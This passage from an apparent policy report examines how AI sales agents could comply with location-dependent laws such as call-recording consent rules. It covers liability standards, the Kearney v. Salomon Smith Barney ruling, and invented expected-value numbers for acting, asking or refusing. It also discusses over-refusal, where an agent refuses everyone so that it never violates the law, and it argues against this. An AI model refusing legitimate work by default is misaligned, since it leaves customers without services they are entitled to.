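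O'Keefe and colleagues' test asks what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have expected. Its result in the Berlin case depends on what counts as "the agent". The shop isn't liable if the agent is the sales sub-agent, which had no information about Berlin, but the system as a whole had the email. The shop designed the system and could have divided it differently, so a court has a good reason not to let that division decide the case.

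Software is easier to judge than a human company when the question is what it was told. An employee can forget what a customer said or lie about it, but if the shop keeps complete logs, they will show exactly which text each sub-agent received and when. The court can then focus on what the system should have done with the email instead of whether anyone saw it.

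## What standard should govern an agent that cannot tell?

The shop's logs might show that its agent had only a Texas number when it recorded the woman in Sacramento, but not whether it should have tried harder to find out where she was. A legislature could make the shop liable under any of four standards: strict liability, actual knowledge, reason to know or reasonable inquiry. It could also specify what the agent should do when it can't tell where someone is. The simplest instruction is the strictest-law default, which treats everyone as if they were in the place with the most demanding rule.

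### The standards of liability

Strict liability is the easiest standard to apply, because a court only has to establish where the woman was. OFAC uses it for civil sanctions penalties, and the law professor David Vladeck proposed it in 2014 for driverless car accidents that can't be traced to anyone's fault. Insurance can weaken the incentive that strict liability gives companies to improve. Lawfare reports that some scholars think liability makes an insured company safer only if the insurer prices the risk accurately or helps to reduce it, and cyber insurers seem to have done neither. The strongest objection to strict liability is that a company can take every available precaution and still be liable, which was also the objection behind the ruling against Utah's location rule.

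An actual-knowledge standard would suit small businesses and customers who dislike questions. EFF read Utah's statute this way, but it was interpreting a law rather than proposing a rule for agents, so the argument for using the standard here is this report's own. The shop could comply without investigating anyone, and its logs would usually show whether the woman had said where she was. But the shop could also keep its agent ignorant by telling it to avoid small talk and leave delivery details until the recording was over. Software would probably follow such orders on nearly every call, while a human salesman might forget them or complain about them.

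A reason-to-know standard also avoids extra questions. Washington State's law on deceptive email uses it, though the case for extending it to agents is again constructed. It is hard to decide what a reasonable actor would infer, because a language model can infer a location from a remark that would mean nothing to most sales assistants. If courts expected an agent to draw every inference a good model can, the shop would have a reason to let its agent guess locations from names and slang.

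Reasonable inquiry has support from Australia's eSafety, which expects platforms to take reasonable steps, and from Utah's lawyers, who wanted the court to read their statute that way. Negligence law offers a way to match the effort to the stakes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. An agent should therefore make more effort before shipping a controlled chemical than before sending a catalogue. The drawback is that the shop may not know whether it did enough until a court decides.

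Even so, reasonable inquiry is the best general standard of the four. It gives the shop a reason to find out where people are but lets it stop looking at some point.

### *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney*

A business can sometimes obey the strictest law at so little cost that it hardly matters where anyone is. The best example is the California Supreme Court's *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), because it concerned recorded calls.

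Kelly Kearney and Mark Levy worked in California for a company that WorldCom, a large telecommunications firm, bought in 1996. They received WorldCom stock options that they could exercise only through the broker Salomon Smith Barney, whose Atlanta office handled their accounts. They spoke to its brokers by phone many times. Later, apparently during a dispute over the advice they had received, they learned that the office had been recording the calls without telling them.

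Georgia, like Texas, lets one party to a call record it without telling the others. Kearney and Levy sued under California's stricter law on behalf of all the Atlanta office's Californian clients. They wanted damages, restitution and an order to stop the recordings. The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. An appeals court agreed. It thought applying California law would be a "legalistic 'gotcha'" against a firm that had followed the law of the state where it made the recordings.

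The California Supreme Court unanimously took a different view of future calls. It compared how much each state's interests would suffer if the other's law applied, without trying to decide which law was wiser. California's would suffer badly, because a national firm could escape the statute by phoning its Californian customers from an office outside the state. Firms in California would still have to obey it and could be at a competitive disadvantage.

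Georgia would lose very little. California's statute forbids only secret recording, and nothing in Georgia law requires a firm to record secretly. The Atlanta office could therefore obey both states by telling everyone at the start of the call that it was recording, and anyone who objected could hang up.

The court refused, however, to award damages or restitution for recordings made before its decision, although the statute entitled an injured person to $5,000 or three times the actual damage, whichever was greater. Courts applying the laws of Florida, Massachusetts, New York and Texas had disagreed about which state's law governed an interstate recording. A firm could reasonably have relied on the law of the state where its employee was, and Georgia had a legitimate interest in protecting firms that did. The court added that damages couldn't deter conduct that had already happened.

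The court therefore applied Georgia law to claims for money over past calls and California law to everything else. Levy could keep seeking an order against the recordings, though Kearney had already settled. The court also warned out-of-state companies doing business in California that they would face the full range of civil penalties for future violations.

This leniency covered uncertainty about the law, not about a person's location. The plaintiffs held accounts with the firm, which could presumably tell that they were in California, and the court assumed that the firm could easily identify calls with clients there. It suggested that the firm could use caller ID for incoming calls, or that an employee could "simply inquire where the client is calling from". Caller ID is now weaker evidence of location, but an agent can still ask where the caller is.

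The court's decision didn't cover an individual who records an isolated personal call, or a business with specific grounds to suspect a caller of wrongdoing. Salomon could still try to prove that complying would force it to change how it treated clients in other states, and that this burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive, but that would be hard to prove about a one-sentence announcement.

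Brokers had received similar advice in 1998 from the National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry's self-regulatory body. It called it an open question which state's law governed an interstate call, and said the best practice "in each case" was to tell customers about the recording. A broker who followed this strictest-law default would already have complied with the court's decision.

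Such a default gives many people a protection that their own state doesn't require. According to Littler's *California's Supreme Court Requires Employers Nationally to Re-Examine Telephone Monitoring Policies*, a law firm's note on the ruling, 38 states required only one party's consent at the time. A Texan who hears the announcement loses a few seconds. The shop may lose a few customers who hang up, and others may speak less freely.

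### When the strictest law costs too much or does not exist

Checking the age of every visitor to a website, as Aylo said Utah's rule would force it to do, is much more burdensome because it would take time and personal information from many people the law wasn't meant to protect.

A strictest-law default can also give obscure rules more force than anyone intended. Lawfare notes that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. It also cites research suggesting that comprehensive automated monitoring of GDPR compliance could activate rules that regulators rarely enforce. An agent that applied the strictest rule it could find anywhere would extend such rules to people whose legislatures had never adopted them. It would be more sensible for the agent to consider only the places where the person is reasonably likely to be.

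Some laws seem to conflict but don't. Salomon argued that California's statute could conflict with federal requirements because certain brokers had to record all their representatives' calls with customers. The court replied that those brokers could record the calls and tell customers they were doing so.

In other cases, the laws do conflict, and an agent cannot satisfy both by following the stricter one. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba. If the German subsidiary of an American firm gets an order from Havana, it may break US law by accepting the order and EU law by refusing it because of the sanctions. The firm may be able to get permission from one side. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Katalina Hernandez Delgado, criticizes the proposal for law-following AI on related grounds, arguing that equating law with a stable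 measure of society's values overlooks that legal systems can conflict.

It may also be unclear which rule is stricter, because a law that protects one person often restricts another. Suppose a customer asks an agent to publish a truthful review that names the man who damaged her sofa. One country's privacy law might entitle him to have his name removed, while another's free speech law protects the review. If the agent always followed the stricter privacy rule, the customer would lose a right she may have at home.

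### Acting, asking and refusing

When there is no easy way to make an act lawful everywhere, the agent has to choose between acting, asking and refusing. In an example with invented numbers, an act is worth 50 and has a 2% chance of being unlawful where the counterparty is, in which case it causes harm *H*. At a loss of 5, the agent can ask a question that catches 80% of the unlawful cases and raises no false alarms.

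If the agent asks, it discovers an unlawful case 1.6% of the time and doesn't act. It misses one 0.4% of the time, so it acts in 98.4% of cases altogether. The average results are:

- acting: 50 − 0.02 × *H*
- asking: 0.984 × 50 − 0.004 × *H* − 5
- refusing: 0

| Harm if unlawful | Acting | Asking | Refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 43.8 | 0 | Act |
| 1,000 | 30 | 40.2 | 0 | Ask |
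| 100,000 | −1,950 | −355.8 | 0 | Refuse |

Asking becomes better than acting once the harm exceeds 362.50, and refusing becomes better than asking above 11,050. These limits depend on what share of unlawful cases the question catches. If it caught 99% instead of 80%, asking would yield about 24 even with a harm of 100,000, so the agent would no longer need to refuse.

Asking also protects the agent against a bad estimate. Suppose the harm is 1,000 and the agent estimates a 2% chance that the act is unlawful, when the chance is really 10%. Acting would then lose 50 on average, while asking would still gain 21.

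Suppose the agent could choose a version of the act that reduces its payoff by 1 but is lawful everywhere, as announcing a recording might be. It would get 49 whatever the harm was. This beats the other three choices in every row of the table, and the agent wouldn't need to know the probability.

### Duties are not prices

In the first row of the table, the agent does best by acting without asking, at a 2% risk of breaking the law each time. If it does this a million times, it will break the law about 20,000 times, and the total will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that number if the cases are independent. A business that takes this risk a million times therefore knows that it will break the law, even though a person who takes it once probably won't.

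The objection is that the law forbids the act, and paying 100 doesn't make it legal. In 1984 the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay to do what is permitted, from sanctions, which they suffer for doing what is forbidden. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had earlier described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what the courts may do to him. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the bad man as part of their theoretical reasons for designing agents to follow the law.

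Suppose instead that an unlawful act causes harm of only 30 and is still worth 50 to the people who benefit. Weighing benefit against harm then favours acting even if the agent is certain that the act is unlawful, so an agent with a duty to obey the law can't decide that way.

But the agent can't avoid every risk. No evidence of location is perfect, and even if the agent asked its question in all million cases, it would still miss 4,000 violations. The calculation is therefore useful for deciding how much evidence of location to gather, but not for deciding whether to obey a law that the agent knows applies. *H* should be the harm to the people the law protects, not the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Otherwise the agent would ask fewer questions wherever enforcement was weak.

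A regulator could also limit the total number of violations. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes probabilistic specifications for legal compliance from formal guarantees. A probabilistic limit might allow one violation in 10,000 acts, which is 100 in a million. In the invented example, if each question catches 80% of what the others missed, one question leaves 4,000 violations, two leave 800, three leave 160 and four leave 32. The agent would therefore need four questions to meet the limit, and few customers would put up with that many about where they are. If an announcement makes the recording lawful wherever the person is, the agent can meet the limit without asking her anything.

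### An order of steps

Before trying to locate anyone, the agent should check whether location matters. If every place where the person might plausibly be allows the act, the agent can go ahead. For this, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving it regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law. If the places have different rules, the agent could take these steps:

1. Use the information it already has, such as the customer file and earlier messages. If two clues contradict each other, treat that as a red flag.
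2. Ask the narrowest question that would settle which rule applies.
3. Choose a version of the act that is lawful everywhere the person is likely to be.
4. Hand the decision to a person who knows more or has more authority.
5. Decline the part of the task that may be unlawful.

The agent should stop as soon as a step solves the problem. It should also skip the question if choosing a lawful version takes less effort. On the recorded call, announcing the recording takes about as long as asking the woman where she is, and it works even if she would have misunderstood the question or lied.

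The agent needs to know which state the woman is in, but it has no reason to ask for her city. Asking only whether she is in California would reveal less about her, but a truthful "no" could still mean that she was in Florida, which was one of about a dozen states that required everyone's consent when the court decided *Kearney*.

An agent doesn't always need permission to choose a lawful way to do a task. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that human agents often receive incomplete instructions, and that the law deals with this partly through rules on the authority an instruction reasonably implies. If the shop tells its agent to record sales calls, it has presumably also authorised the agent to say the one sentence that makes the recording lawful. It probably hasn't authorised the agent to buy a background report on the woman, so the agent should check with the shop first.

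The fourth step has a parallel in the law on human agents, who must sometimes ask their principal for clarification, as Kolt and colleagues note. Lawfare describes a similar idea, "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation limits a system's role and leaves more decisions to people, for instance when the system is too uncertain. But it warns that an agent would be far less efficient if it consulted a lawyer about every legal question.

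Handing the decision to a person helps only if that person can do something the agent can't. A manager at the shop might remember that the customer has moved, or might decide that the recording isn't worth the risk. A manager who has just the same Texas number can only guess. The agent should therefore tell the manager which clues it has checked, which places are still possible and how their rules differ. There is no time for this on a live call, so the agent should leave the recorder off until it gets an answer.

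If the agent has to decline, it should decline as little as possible. If it isn't sure that it may record the woman, it can still stay on the call, sell her the lamp and take written notes.

### Refusing too often and asking too much

If the agent in the invented example refused all million acts, it would avoid 20,000 violations but give up 980,000 lawful acts. Giving up 49 lawful acts to prevent each violation makes sense only if the violations are very harmful. Lawfare describes over-refusal as a problem developers already face, because refusing harmless requests makes a system less useful without making anyone safer. It suggests that people's acceptance of law-following AI may depend on how well developers handle this problem.

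Refusing can also cause harm. A customer who can't buy a lamp from one shop can go to another, but if her bank's agent refuses to send money because it can't tell where she is, she may miss her rent. The comparison gives refusing a value of zero, which is too high for a service that someone urgently needs. If refusing has a value of -500 instead, the agent should be more willing to ask another question or find a person who can help.

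The agent also has to be careful about whom it questions or refuses. Lawfare gives the example of a system that learns from crime statistics to refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman. The shop's agent might learn that Spanish-speaking callers are more often in California, and question only them. This could be unlawful discrimination in places that prohibit practices with unequal effects, even if nobody at the shop intended it. The agent could avoid this by asking everyone the same question or by announcing every recording.

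Even fair questions are a burden. A woman at home alone may not want to tell a machine where she is, and if she deals with ten companies' agents in a day, she may have to answer ten times. The shop's agent should therefore ask only when the answer would change what it does, and explain why it is asking. If she has her own agent, she could let it disclose her state when a legal rule depends on it and keep her more precise location private.

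The standard determines what the shop needs to record. Under reasonable inquiry, the shop should be able to show what its agent asked, what the woman answered and which rule the agent applied. Under strict liability, these records wouldn't excuse a violation, though they might persuade a regulator to reduce the penalty. If the agent announces that it is recording, the shop doesn't need a separate note of her location, because the recording can begin with the announcement.

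The shop should also count refusals and unnecessary questions. An agent that refuses everyone never violates the law, so a manager who saw only the violations might think it was working well. These counts needn't include anyone's location, so keeping them affects customers' privacy very little.

### Should a machine have to do more than a person?

An AI agent can look up a customer's file or send a short question more easily than an employee can. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that existing law, made by and for people, may be ineffective or inappropriate for superhuman agents. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, whose work Lawfare quotes, points out that the law already holds professionals to a higher standard than laypeople, and established experts to a higher one still. She suggests that the standard for algorithms might also be higher than that for a reasonable person.

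Hand's reasoning leads to a similar result without a special rule for machines, because the less a precaution costs, the smaller the harm needed to make it reasonable. In the invented example, asking is better than acting once the harm exceeds 362.50. If the cost of asking fell from 5 to 0.10, that threshold would fall to 56.25. The agent would then have to ask in many cases where an employee could reasonably have acted without asking.

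But automation reduces only the shop's share of the cost. The woman still has to stop and answer, and she gives up the same information whether a machine or a person asks. If she bore 4 of the 5 and the agent eliminated the rest, the limit would fall only to 300. So an agent should have to search the shop's own files much more thoroughly than an employee would, but should question customers only a little more often.

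Scale is another reason to expect more of a machine. If a salesman wrongly assumes that a Texas number belongs to someone in Texas, his manager can correct him but may not know that his colleagues make the same mistake. If an agent makes it, every copy with the same instructions probably does too, and the shop can correct them all at once. After the first complaint from Sacramento, the shop would have a poor excuse for not correcting the other copies.

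A higher standard that covered only machines could lead to more unlawful recordings. Suppose employees unlawfully record 2% of the people they call and an agent unlawfully records 1%. If the shop is liable for the agent's mistakes but courts excuse the employees' mistakes as reasonable, the shop may keep using employees, even though they record people unlawfully twice as often. It would be better to apply the standard to the whole business. If the shop owns software that can find a customer's current state in its files, its human callers should have to use it too.
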